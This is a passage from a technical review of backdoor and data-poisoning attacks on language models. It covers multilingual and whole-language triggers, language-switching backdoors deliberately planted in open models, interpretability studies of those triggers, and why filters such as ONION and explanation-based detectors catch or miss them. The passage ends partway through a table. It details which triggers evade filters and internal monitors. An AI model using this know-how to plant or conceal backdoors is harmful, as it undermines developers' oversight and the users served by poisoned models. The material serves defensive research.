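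The simpler version of the attack assumes that the attacker knows the model's task. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR for classifying news articles and film reviews was between 96.2% and 99.9% for seven trigger languages. The English accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Results were less consistent when the models wrote out their answers. Wang and colleagues tested four models on three sets of questions, with three trigger languages and both payloads. The ASR was above 90% in 46 of the 72 combinations. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it was above 90% in only 6 of 24, and for GLM-4-9B it ranged from 25.5% to 62.9%.

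They also measured how often a backdoored model answered an English question in another language. The rate was below 2% in every case except for a DeepSeek model with German as the trigger, which did this for 40.5% of English commonsense questions. Clean accuracy and this false-alarm rate both come from English questions, so they don't show whether Dutch questions would also trigger a German backdoor. They might, since TUBA's backdoors often worked in languages the attacker hadn't poisoned.

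The trigger in these models also seems to have been a particular kind of French question rather than any French text. After training on poisoned commonsense questions, Llama produced the payload for 96.6% of French questions from the same dataset, 74.1% of French science questions, and only 5.8% of French questions about everyday physical tasks.

BadLingual itself is meant to make the backdoor work for any question. The attacker trains a chat model on general conversation in the trigger language, looks for variations that fail to activate the backdoor, and trains on those too. The table compares this with similar training without the search for failures. The ASRs are averages over six sets of questions, with the insult as the payload.

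| Model | Trigger language | ASR without the extra search | ASR with BadLingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 51.4% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Italian | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | French | 40.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | German | 57.0% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | Italian | 43.2% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | French | 66.8% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | German | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Italian | 13.8% | 38.4% |
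| Qwen2.5 7B | French | 16.7% | 24.8% |

On average, the ASR rose by 12 percentage points, from 37.6% to 49.6%. Wang and colleagues emphasise the best of the nine results, a rise of 37 points, but in two cases the ASR fell. Average English accuracy was at most 2.7 points below that of the original models. The ASRs for Qwen2.5 may be low because it often put Chinese into its replies, whatever language the user had written in.

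### Every speaker sets it off

Like TUBA's sport trigger, a whole-language trigger needs no help from the attacker, but it is hard to keep secret even if it works only some of the time. French on Qwen2.5 had an ASR of 24.8%. At that rate, a user who asked ten questions in French would have a 94% chance of seeing the insult at least once, if each question were independent (1 − 0.752¹⁰). At an ASR of 77.9%, most users would see it on their first question.

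The developer might still miss the backdoor by testing only in English. It would probably go unnoticed longest in a language that few of the developer's staff or customers speak. Wrong answers would also attract less attention than insults, because users might blame the model's poor grasp of their language. Wrong answers in a less widely spoken language may be the most realistic danger, but the experiments don't cover them. The trigger languages were all major ones, and Wang and colleagues left wrong answers out of the general version because the attacker wouldn't know what form users' questions would take.

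### A phrase that changes the output language

Language can also be the payload instead of the trigger, as in the English-to-German backdoor of Souly and colleagues. Researchers like a change of language as a payload because it is harmless and software can detect it. It also appears during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of open English-French models that their developers poisoned on purpose so that other researchers could study the result. The pretraining data contained two triggers, each made of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned texts, and each text appeared only once in a model's 2 to 4 trillion training tokens. The developers tested the triggers on 1,000 English documents from outside the training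 data.

| Model size | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The triggers made up at most 0.00005% of the training tokens, so a backdoor can survive a large amount of clean text. But 25,600 texts is about 100 times the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish payload. The experiment therefore doesn't show how few texts would be enough to change the language.

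The developers of Apertus, another open model family, included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, in the pretraining data to make the models respond in German. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that the released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger in early tests, and suggest that there may have been too few examples.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor, though. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports this for a backdoor that makes a fine-tuned model answer in German when a prompt contains the name Michael. The effect also depends on the source of the clean data. One experiment mixed 10,000 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean number sequences and 10,000 general instructions. The model answered triggered prompts in German 28.4% of the time when the original model had written the answers to those instructions, but 10.4% of the time when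 the instructions kept their existing answers. These averages are rough, since the five runs behind the 28.4% figure ranged from 16% to 52%.

### Shared attention heads

The Gaperon models let researchers examine how a known trigger works inside a model. In each layer, attention heads bring information from other tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Researchers use activation patching to find the parts that produce the trigger's effect. They run the model with and without the trigger, copy one internal value from the triggered run into the untriggered run, and measure how much this moves the output towards French.

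In February 2026, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues used this method in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* to test whether the backdoor uses its own components of the model. Using 1,000 English passages, they compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length. For each trigger, they identified the ten attention heads with the largest effect on the output. They then left out the triggers and identified the ten heads that mattered most when the preceding text was in French or German rather than English.

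They measured the overlap between the two sets of heads, A and B, with the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the 8-billion-parameter model, J was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, which means the two sets of ten heads shared five heads for French (5/15) and six for German (6/14). Across all the models, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Two random sets would have an expected J below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over parts of the model that already control the output language.

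The evidence is better for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made a German continuation much less probable, both with the trigger and after ordinary German text. It had no significant effect on French continuations in the two larger models. The French heads carry information about the language, but the larger models don't seem to need them to write French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is almost a default language for these models because they saw so much of it in training.

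### A signal that language probes miss

In May 2026, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, numbered 0 to 31. Their account has the following steps:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger into the vector for its last token. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
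2. The signal then passes through the middle layers. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, labels the text as English for most of this stretch, although the model is about to write French.
3. In layer 31, the feed-forward block turns the signal into a preference for French words. This block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The trigger words usually worked in other orders, even though training always used the same one. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens that make up the words usually stopped the trigger from working, though the model still favoured French after 12% of scrambled versions.

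Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural direction for French. This is hard to establish because they found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden. The probe result is firmer, because the same probes correctly identified ordinary French text at every layer. But they trained each probe on only 30 pairs of sentences, and a probe with more varied training data might do better.

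They also found that corrupting the last token's vector at any layer eliminated the switch to French. This is almost inevitable at the final layer, since the model predicts the next word from that vector. The result is more informative for earlier layers, because it means later layers didn't recover the signal from the trigger words.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two studies mostly describe different parts of the process. The three French heads with the clearest overlap in the February study are in layers 27 and 30, while the May study's probes miss the signal most clearly in layers 17 to 26. The signal could therefore pass through the middle layers in an unfamiliar form and reach the components that normally process language near the end. Kulumba and colleagues interpret their final-layer result as confirming the earlier study.

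However, the May study found that no single component between layers 8 and 30 made a clear positive contribution, apart from an unstable effect in layer 17. That is difficult to reconcile with the other study's finding of important heads in layers 27 and 30. The studies used different comparison inputs and measured French in different ways, which may explain the discrepancy, but neither reran the other's test.

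The February result makes detection harder for methods that look for unusual activity, because much of the activity is ordinary language processing. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the language heads instead. Those heads are also active whenever a user legitimately asks for French, so a monitor would also need information about which language the user wanted. The May result means that a monitor looking for signs of French in the middle layers could miss the trigger. Both studies warn that disabling the parts involved could damage the model's normal abilities.

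A defender can easily see a language switch in the output without looking inside the model. These methods would be more useful for payloads that are harder to spot, but Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse mechanisms the model already has.

### Recognising the trigger and controlling the behaviour

In September 2026, Antoun and colleagues broke the signal into smaller pieces with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each internal vector x as a sum of a few of them:

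x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is the feature's activation, which is usually zero. Researchers can remove a feature by setting hⱼ to zero, or steer the model by adding dⱼ to its internal vector.

Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active on prompts with a trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They tested whether those features controlled the output. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output identified the French trigger perfectly (an F1 score of 1.0). Yet steering with it produced French responses to only 1% of ordinary English prompts, and removing the selected attention features didn't weaken the backdoor.

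Features in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, gave much more control. Steering with one of them produced French for 89% of ordinary prompts. Removing the selected features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and the rate of German from 92% to 0%. These are among the best results from a search over many settings, and the autoencoders' training data contained far more triggered examples than the models' own pretraining data.

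The study also clarifies that "hidden" in the May result means the middle layers contain clear evidence of the trigger, but in a form that doesn't look like French. Defenders who have examples of the trigger can find this evidence, but a search for French may miss it.

Steering with the German trigger's features almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because an autoencoder trained without any triggered text yielded another feature that produced German for 93% of ordinary prompts. The features that activate on the German trigger may not be the ones that make the model write German.

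Antoun and colleagues say the autoencoders trained without triggered text approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. Some features still identified triggered prompts fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 82% for French and 91% for German. But an auditor would need triggered prompts to calculate those scores, and without such prompts would have to choose among tens of thousands of features. A feature that makes the model write French doesn't prove there is a backdoor either, since a clean bilingual model presumably has such a feature too.

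## Why input filters miss these triggers

An input filter checks or rewrites text before it reaches the model. The filter doesn't need access to the model's weights, so a company can use one with a commercial model it can't inspect. Developers can use the same methods to clean training data. But each filter relies on triggers having some feature that ordinary text lacks, and an attacker can choose a trigger without that feature.

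### ONION deletes surprising words

ONION, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for words that make a text less fluent. It measures fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the words easy to predict. For a text of n words, where P(wᵢ) is the probability of word i given the words before it:

perplexity = (P(w₁) × P(w₂) × … × P(wₙ))^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 25 means that, on average, the language model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 25 equally likely words. ONION calculates the perplexity of the whole text, p₀, then removes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity of the remaining text, pᵢ. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) gives the suspicion score of word i as

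fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION scores each word by how much more fluent the text is without it, and deletes every word that scores above a threshold. *WeDef* (2022), a study of defences for text classifiers, set the threshold using some examples with trusted labels.

The sentence "The plot vellinook was very dull" contains the trigger from the toy example. Suppose the language model gives the six words probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000,000, 1/50, 1/20 and 1/100. The perplexity is then 10^(14/6), or about 215. Without the nonsense word, the probability of "was" rises from 1/50 to 1/5, and the perplexity falls to 10^(7/5), or about 25. The other rows use similar invented probabilities.

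| Text | Perplexity | Suspicion score of the removed word |
|---|---|---|
| The plot vellinook was very dull | 215 | |
| The plot was very dull | 25 | "vellinook": 190 |
| The vellinook was very dull | 251 | "plot": −36 |
| The plot vellinook was dull | 398 | "very": −183 |

The nonsense word is easy to find. Removing an ordinary word raises the perplexity, because the nonsense word then makes up a larger share of the text.

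Now suppose the trigger is a fluent sentence, "It rained on Sunday", added after the clean review. If its words have probabilities of 1/10, 1/1,000, 1/10 and 1/10, the perplexity of the whole text is about 28, barely higher than before. Removing "rained" makes "on" much harder to predict and raises the perplexity to about 32, so "rained" scores −4. ONION scores one word at a time, so it can miss a sentence that doesn't belong in a film review if each word is natural in that sentence.

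### ONION against translated triggers

He and colleagues tested ONION on their cross-lingual backdoors, using the multilingual model mGPT to calculate perplexity. On BLOOM, with poison in Spanish and Indonesian, ONION lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 61.6% to 51.9% for the hateful sentence and from 74.7% to 63.0% for refusals in English. On GPT-4o, the ASR for refusals in the user's language was still 89.3% after French poisoning and 82.9% after Chinese poisoning.

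The BLOOM figures slightly exaggerate ONION's effect because only the averages without ONION include Chinese, a language in which the attack worked well. The table uses the same 11 languages for both averages.

| Model and payload | ASR without ONION | ASR with ONION |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, hateful sentence | 58.8% | 51.9% |
| BLOOM, refusal in English | 72.4% | 63.0% |
| BLOOM, refusal in the user's language | 53.9% | 46.9% |
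| BLOOM, brand name | 55.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o, refusal in the user's language (French poison) | 99.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o, refusal in the user's language (Chinese poison) | 99.0% | 82.9% |

ONION's effect also varied widely by language. For BLOOM's hateful sentence, the attack success rate fell from 95.0% to 73.5% in English and from 98.7% to 51.3% in French, and these two falls make up about 90% of the total across languages. In Portuguese and Russian, the rate was the same to one decimal place with and without ONION, which suggests that ONION removed almost nothing the attack depended on.

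On GPT-4o with French poison, the largest falls in ASR were in Japanese (from 95.3% to 44.7%) and Thai (from 100% to 58.0%). The ASR in Korean stayed at 97.7%. Spacing may explain the difference, since Korean puts spaces between words but Japanese and Thai don't. If ONION split the text at spaces, it would have treated a whole Japanese trigger sentence as one word and could have deleted it in one step. It might also have deleted users' requests in the same way, but He and colleagues don't report how well the models handled clean requests after filtering.

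### ONION against language patterns

Zheng and colleagues tested ONION on Llama 3 8B with four kinds of trigger, including CL-Attack's order of languages. Their version deleted the most suspicious word for the rare-word trigger. For the others, it deleted the most suspicious sentence if the text had at least two sentences. The table shows the ASR first without ONION, then with it.

| Trigger | Film reviews (SST-2) | Star ratings (MARC) | Questions about a passage (MLQA) |
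|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100%, then 10.0% | 75.0%, then 62.5% | 67.0%, then 34.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 100%, then 4.5% | 100%, then 38.5% | 99.0%, then 45.5% |
| Biblical writing style | 84.5%, then 93.5% | 78.5%, then 97.5% | 56.0%, then 25.0% |
| Order of languages | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 97.5% |

ONION did much better against a fixed sentence here than in He and colleagues' tests, probably because it could delete the whole sentence. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger also doesn't know whether to delete words or sentences.

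The results for the order of languages are harder to explain. The backdoor normally fails if one of the three languages is missing, so it should have stopped working if ONION had deleted one of the three parts. ONION may have left other sentences in the same language as the ones it deleted. Or the model may have learned a different pattern, since Zheng and colleagues also filtered the training data. If ONION removed the same part from the training examples and the test inputs, the model could have learned the order of the two remaining languages. Filtering only the inputs of a model that already had the backdoor might have worked better.

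Wang and colleagues tested ONION on the simpler version of their whole-language attack, using mBERT, a small multilingual classifier. With German, French or Italian as the trigger, the attack still succeeded 86.7% to 98.4% of the time after filtering. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, it succeeded 77.5% of the time on news articles and 64.2% on film reviews. ONION also lowered the clean accuracy of the language-trigger models by about three percentage points.

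Wang and colleagues conclude that language triggers are robust to ONION, but the default settings they used may have made the filter too weak for the experiment to show much about these triggers. In the same experiment, a rare-word trigger kept an ASR of 88.7% on news articles and 93.7% on film reviews, although ONION is designed to remove rare words. In Zheng and colleagues' test on film reviews, ONION reduced the ASR for a rare word to 10%. There is still good reason to expect ONION to fail against language triggers, because a fluent German sentence doesn't need to contain any word that is unusual in German.

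### Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, and sometimes the trigger

A paraphrasing filter uses a language model to reword each request. This can work if the trigger is in the wording, since a good paraphrase would probably drop a nonsense word. But a topic or name trigger is part of what the user is asking, which even a better paraphraser would have to preserve. A reworded question about football is still about sport, and a reworded question about Obama still has to name him.

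GPT-4o's backdoor still worked when He and colleagues reworded its trigger sentence, but this didn't fully test a paraphrasing filter. They wrote the four new versions themselves and kept the trigger in every request, whereas a language model rewriting the whole request might leave out a sentence that adds nothing to it. A filter that shortens requests might therefore work better than one that only rewords them.

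### Translation can remove a trigger or activate it

Back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back, tends to replace unusual phrasing with more standard phrasing, so it is suited to removing triggers based on grammar. According to *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), Qi and colleagues used back-translation and changes to sentence structure to eliminate many of these triggers.

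Back-translation should be much less effective against He and colleagues' triggers, which already work in translation. A trigger that consists of the request's language would also survive, because back-translation returns a German request to German. Zheng and colleagues mention an earlier attack that uses back-translation to create its trigger, so a back-translation filter could add that trigger to every user's input.

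Translating mixed-language text into one language is more promising against CL-Attack. Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced the ASR from 100% to between 33.0% and 35.5% on the three tasks, with almost no change in clean performance. They suggest that the backdoor sometimes survived because translated text has distinctive wording, which can itself become a trigger.

Their procedure may have made this more likely. They translated only mixed-language texts, in both the training data and the test inputs, and apparently kept the attacker's answers in the translated training examples. The clean examples were each in one language and weren't translated, so the model could easily learn to associate translated wording with the payload. A defender who deleted the mixed-language examples, or translated only the inputs to the finished model, might do better.

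Wang and colleagues propose translating every request into English to stop whole-language backdoors, but they didn't test this directly. They also advise against doing it routinely, because translation introduces errors and prevents the model from using what it knows about a particular language and culture.

Translating inputs into English could also make a cross-lingual backdoor worse. BLOOM's backdoor for the hateful sentence almost never worked in German or Thai but usually worked in English. If a translator turned a German or Thai trigger into something close to the English one, the filter would activate the backdoor for those users.

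### Screening the training data

A developer can also look for poison before training. *WeDef* describes two older methods that search for trigger words. BFClass looks for suspicious words associated with a particular label, then checks whether removing them changes the poisoned model's predictions. The other inserts a candidate word into 100 clean examples and treats it as a trigger if more than 90% of the predictions change. This test would catch "vellinook" in the toy example, where it made the classifier label 96% of negative reviews positive.

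Both methods assume that the trigger is a single word and the payload is a label. They are poorly suited to a trigger sentence made of common words, or to a topic that people can mention in many ways. Models that write free text also lack a fixed set of labels to compare.

The payload can be easier to find than the trigger. When He and colleagues poisoned one language with the hateful sentence, they added 1,000 identical responses to the training data. A defender who searched for duplicates would find them without knowing the trigger. Refusals are harder to find because their wording varies, but many refusals to harmless requests should still look suspicious.

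Checking questions and answers can't expose poison that exists only in the reasoning traces, so a defender would have to check the traces too. A word-level perplexity filter would probably miss a fluent product recommendation like those in *Thought-Transfer*, although a search for brand names might find it.

DarkMind's trigger appears in the model's own reasoning, after any filter has checked the user's question. Hu and colleagues say in their survey that ONION and similar defences remain insufficient against reasoning backdoors in general.

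### Weaker checks in less widely used languages

In some of the poor-quality web datasets that He and colleagues warn about, only a tiny fraction of the sentences are adequate, so poison doesn't stand out. A filter strict enough to remove the poison would also delete most of the dataset.

A perplexity filter's suspicion score is the difference between two perplexities, so its size depends on how well the language model predicts the language. A 10% change is 3 points if ordinary text has a perplexity of 30, but 80 points if it has a perplexity of 800. A filter with a threshold chosen for English could therefore delete many harmless words in a language the model predicts poorly. Setting a separate threshold for each language requires trusted examples in that language, which may be scarce.

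People can check the data instead, as He and colleagues recommend, though they acknowledge that this is expensive. The developer also needs reviewers who know each language.

These experiments tested filters only in widely used languages, so they don't measure how much worse filters are in low-resource languages. ONION failed in Portuguese and Russian, which suggests that having plenty of text in a language isn't enough to make the filter work.

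### Many triggers are still visible

Hu and colleagues also describe the weaknesses of reasoning backdoors from the attacker's perspective. Most need an explicit trigger in the input, which filters and human readers can detect. Poisoned training data can leave traces that an audit could find, and someone who inspects a prompt may notice poisoned demonstrations. BadChain's phrase triggers, for example, use rare words that would look odd to a reader.

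This is consistent with the survey's view that ONION is insufficient, because a trigger can get past that one filter and still be obvious to a person or to a rule written for that kind of trigger. For instance, software can easily flag a short text that switches between three languages. He and colleagues also describe their added sentences as easy to detect, even though ONION usually failed to stop them. They didn't test a filter on their name and topic triggers.

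The survey predicts that attackers will move towards triggers based on meaning. Names and topics already serve as such triggers. They give a filter nothing unusual to remove, but they are harder to keep secret from ordinary users. The hardest trigger to defend against is probably a specific subject that few people ask about.

### Filters and triggers compared

Paired percentages are the attack success rates (ASRs) without and then with the filter. A single percentage is the ASR with the filter. Anything else in an entry marked "untested" is a prediction based on how the filter works.

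| Trigger or poison | ONION | Paraphrasing | Back-translation | Translation into one language | Word-level screening of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100%, then 10% in one test on film reviews; 100%, then 94% in another | Untested; should often work | Untested | Untested | Designed for this |
| Added fluent sentence | Deleting words: 99%, then 83–89% on GPT-4o. Deleting sentences: 100%, then 5% on film reviews | Above 95% remained after rewording by hand | Untested; likely to fail if the trigger works in translation | Untested; could activate a cross-lingual backdoor | Untested; likely to fail |
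| Grammar or style | Inconsistent for style; little effect on grammar | Untested | Reported to work well on grammar; untested on style | Untested | Untested; likely to fail |
| Topic or name | Untested; likely to fail | Untested; likely to fail | Untested; likely to fail | Untested; likely to fail | Untested; a name is easier to find than a topic |
| Order of languages | 98–100% remained | Untested; should help if the output is in one language | Untested | 100%, then 33–36% | Untested; likely to fail |
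| Whole language | 87–98% remained, but the filter also missed rare words | Untested; likely to fail if the language stays the same | Untested; likely to fail | Untested; should help if the new language isn't the trigger | Untested |
| Poison only in reasoning traces | Untested; likely to fail | Untested; likely to fail | Untested; likely to fail | Untested; likely to fail | Untested; would have to include the traces |

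## What a backdoored model says when it explains itself

A defender can also ask the model to explain its answer after giving it. If a trigger caused a wrong label, the input contains no good reason for that label, and the explanation may reveal this. Ge, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Backdoors Speak* on models they had backdoored themselves. They poisoned only the labels or responses, and used the explanations as evidence of a backdoor rather than as a way to plant one.

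### Explanations for a label the trigger chose

Ge and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama 3 8B using three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), tweets (Twitter Emotion) and harmful requests (AdvBench). They repeated the film-review experiment on DeepSeek 7B. For the main test, they fine-tuned Llama on 500 clean reviews and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was the word "random" at the end of a review, and the payload was the label "positive".

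They then took 100 clean and 100 triggered reviews, added "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because" (or "negative because") after each one, and had the model complete the sentence five times. GPT-4o scored the completions from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Model | Reviews | Relevance | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, backdoored | Clean | 4.48 | 4.06 | 4.09 |
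| Llama 3 8B, backdoored | Triggered | 2.01 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3 8B, no backdoor | Clean | 4.26 | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, no backdoor | Triggered | 3.75 | 2.99 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek 7B, backdoored | Clean | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| DeepSeek 7B, backdoored | Triggered | 2.07 | 1.85 | 1.93 |

The backdoored Llama model's explanations scored much lower for triggered reviews than for clean ones, and two human raters saw the drop too. Their overall scores were 1.49 and 1.57 for explanations of triggered reviews, against 4.84 and 4.45 for clean ones. Lowering the poisoning rate from 9% to 2% hardly changed the scores for triggered reviews. But a defender couldn't use one cut-off score for every model, because DeepSeek's explanations of clean reviews scored lower than the clean Llama model's explanations of triggered ones.

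The explanations of triggered reviews were also less consistent. Ge and colleagues compared each review's five explanations in pairs, by the share of words they had in common and by similarity of meaning. On DeepSeek, the average word overlap was 0.074 for clean reviews and 0.063 for triggered ones. The difference is statistically significant but probably too small to show whether a single review was triggered. The first version of the study, from 2024, described the explanations of triggered reviews as more consistent, although its significance tests support the published version.

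The evidence for generation tasks is weak, although the published abstract describes the pattern as consistent across classification and generation. On AdvBench, the test for similarity of meaning found no sign that clean explanations were more consistent (p = 0.95). The AdvBench model was also only 41% accurate on clean inputs, so it was a poor example of a model that behaves normally without the trigger.

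### Naming the trigger without explaining it

About 17% of the explanations for triggered reviews mentioned the trigger. In one, the model called "random" a fun word, and in another it took the word as a sign of creativity. In others, it ignored the trigger and described praise that wasn't in the review. For a review that complained the film was very slow, the model listed "very", "slow" and "random" as positive words.

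An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the answer, whether or not it sounds plausible. The explanations that mention "random" are faithful in a limited sense, because they identify the right word but give an invented reason why it matters. None of the published examples describes a rule that links the word to the label. The 17% figure also needs a comparison, since the model might mention an odd word at the end of a review even if the word had no effect on the label. Ge and colleagues could have added a different stray word to the triggered reviews and counted how often the model mentioned each.

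### When the prediction appears inside the model

Ge and colleagues also used a tuned lens to read the backdoored Llama model's next-token prediction at each layer. The lens applies a small learned correction (Ah + b) to the layer's internal vector h, then uses the model's normal output step to convert the result into probabilities for the next token.

To summarise these readings, they averaged the probability of the predicted token over the last ten layers:

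(P_(L−9) + P_(L−8) + … + P_L) / 10

Here L is the last layer and Pᵢ is the probability at layer i. The 2024 version calls this score mean prediction confidence, and the published version calls it mean emergence depth. A token that emerges early has a high probability in more of the ten layers, so it gets a higher score. For example, a token with a probability of 0.1 in the first two of these layers and 0.9 in the other eight scores 0.74. A token with a probability of 0.05 in the first seven and 0.9 in the last three scores about 0.31.

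The 100 clean reviews scored higher than the 100 triggered ones (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰). Ge and colleagues conclude that the prediction for a triggered review emerges only in the last few layers. The score alone can't establish this, because a token with a steady probability of 0.31 in all ten layers would get the same score as the late-emerging token in the example. Their layer-by-layer plots are better evidence, but they cover only one review.

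According to the abstract, this measurement concerns the tokens of the explanation, but in the 2024 version the prompt stops just before the label, so the measured token is "positive" or "negative". This makes the result more useful in one respect, because the model produced the label itself rather than having to justify one. But the late prediction may come from a conflict between the review and the trigger. A clean model might show the same pattern on a review with mixed opinions, and a backdoored model might not show it on a triggered review that is actually positive.

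### Attention to the input and to the new text

The other internal measurement covers the explanation itself. As the model writes each new token, its attention heads give a weight to every earlier token. Ge and colleagues averaged these weights over the tokens of the input, A(input), and over the tokens the model had already written, A(new). They then calculated the lookback ratio:

A(input) / (A(input) + A(new))

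If the average input token gets 1% of the attention and the average new token gets 3%, the ratio is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. In the final layer, across 300 explanations of each kind, the ratio was lower for triggered reviews (p ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷), meaning that the model attended less to the review and more to what it had just written.

This fits the poor relevance scores, but it doesn't show that a backdoor causes the shift. A model explaining why a hostile review is positive will find little support in the review, whatever caused the label. The measurement also requires access to the weights, as activation-based detectors do.

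### A detector that may only be checking the label

Ge and colleagues report accuracies of 97.5–98.8% for detectors based on the explanations. One detector prompts GPT-4o with five labelled examples to judge whether a new explanation came from a clean or a backdoored model. It was 97.5% accurate on film reviews with the word trigger. With the same five examples, it was 96.5% accurate on reviews with a sentence trigger and 82% accurate on tweets with the word trigger.

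All three backdoored examples in the detector's prompt contain the trigger word, and neither clean example does. The detector can't just have searched for that word, because it did well on the unfamiliar sentence trigger and worse on tweets that contained the familiar word. But the prompt also includes the whole review and its label, so GPT-4o can detect that a hostile review is labeled "positive" without using the explanation. A simple test would be to remove the explanations and measure how far accuracy falls.

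If the detector mainly responds to wrong labels, ordinary mistakes will also set it off. Suppose a classifier mislabels 3% of clean reviews, and an attacker uses the trigger in one of every 10,000 reviews. A detector that caught every wrong label would raise about 300 false alarms for each attack. Its alarms could still be useful for checking the classifier's quality, but they would be poor evidence of a backdoor. The defender also needs several known triggered examples to write the prompt, so they must already have found the backdoor.

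### The missing control

The same problem affects the main result. The prompt requires the model to justify the label it is given, and the trigger usually makes that label wrong. The low scores could therefore measure how hard it is to justify a wrong label.

Work on models without backdoors suggests that this matters. *LIREx* (2020) describes a system for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Part of it picks out the words that support a given label. When the sentence contained no obvious support for that label, the system tended to pick words that supported the correct label instead. The system was much smaller than Llama and highlighted words instead of writing explanations, but it shows that a label and its justification can disagree without a backdoor.

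The study's only control is the clean Llama model in the table above. Its overall score fell from 3.82 to 3.30 when the reviews contained the trigger, a much smaller drop than the backdoored model's. But Ge and colleagues don't state which label the clean model had to justify. If it justified its own label, that label was usually correct, and the comparison shows only that adding a stray word does little harm.

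A proper control would vary the trigger and the label separately:

| Model | Trigger | Label to justify | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | No | Usually correct | 4.09 |
| Backdoored | Yes | Usually wrong | 1.96 |
| Backdoored | No | Wrong | Not reported |
| Backdoored | Yes | Correct | Not reported |
| No backdoor | No | Usually correct | 3.82 |
| No backdoor | Yes | Not stated | 3.30 |
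| No backdoor | No | Wrong | Not reported |

The third row would be the most informative. If the backdoored model also scored about 2 when it had to justify a wrong label without the trigger, the wrong label would explain the whole effect. A score of 3.5 would suggest that the trigger itself damages the explanation. The fourth row needs reviews that really are positive, so that the backdoor is active but the label is right. Both tests would take little work because the models and prompts already exist.

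### Checking whether the explanation fits the input

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, built a more practical detector, which needs no triggered examples. The defender asks the model for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then calculates how much of the summary comes from the input:

drift = 1 − max(G₁, G₂)

G₁ is the share of the summary's content words that also appear in the input. G₂ is the highest similarity between the summary and any one clause of the input, with more weight on unusual words. If three of a summary's four content words appear in the input and G₂ is below 0.75, the drift is 0.25. A summary that has nothing in common with the input has a drift of 1.

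The defender measures drift on 256 clean examples and sets a separate threshold for each predicted label, aiming to reject about 5% of clean inputs. The examples include some that the model ordinarily gets wrong, so the thresholds allow for some badly justified labels.

Liu and Zou tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on five classification datasets with four kinds of trigger. Without the check, the attack success rate was at least 98.7%. On four of the datasets, the check lowered it to 1.9% or less while rejecting at most 3.7% of clean inputs. On the fifth, a dataset of news articles, the success rate with the check was 1% for Mistral but between 1.2% and 50.3% for Qwen2.5, depending on the trigger. The check did better in every comparison than the other detectors, including ONION and Chain-of-Scrutiny, which looks for contradictions between reasoning and answer.

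These results are surprisingly good given the explanations in *When Backdoors Speak*. For the review that called a film very slow, the explanation of the wrong label repeated "slow" and "random" from the text. The explanation of the correct label mentioned disappointment, frustration and the film's pace, but the review uses none of those words. A check based on shared words would therefore score the wrong label's explanation higher. The backdoored models in the newer study presumably wrote much more generic summaries, perhaps because the poisoned data trained them only to output a label. If so, how well the method works depends on how the attacker trained the model.

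Liu and Zou tested this dependence on Qwen2.5 and news articles, using an adaptive attacker who also trains the model to write explanations that fit the input. The first column below gives the chance that a random triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover the four kinds of trigger.

| Check | Chance of ranking a triggered input higher | ASR when rejecting 10% of clean inputs | ASR when rejecting 20% of clean inputs |
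|---|---|---|---|
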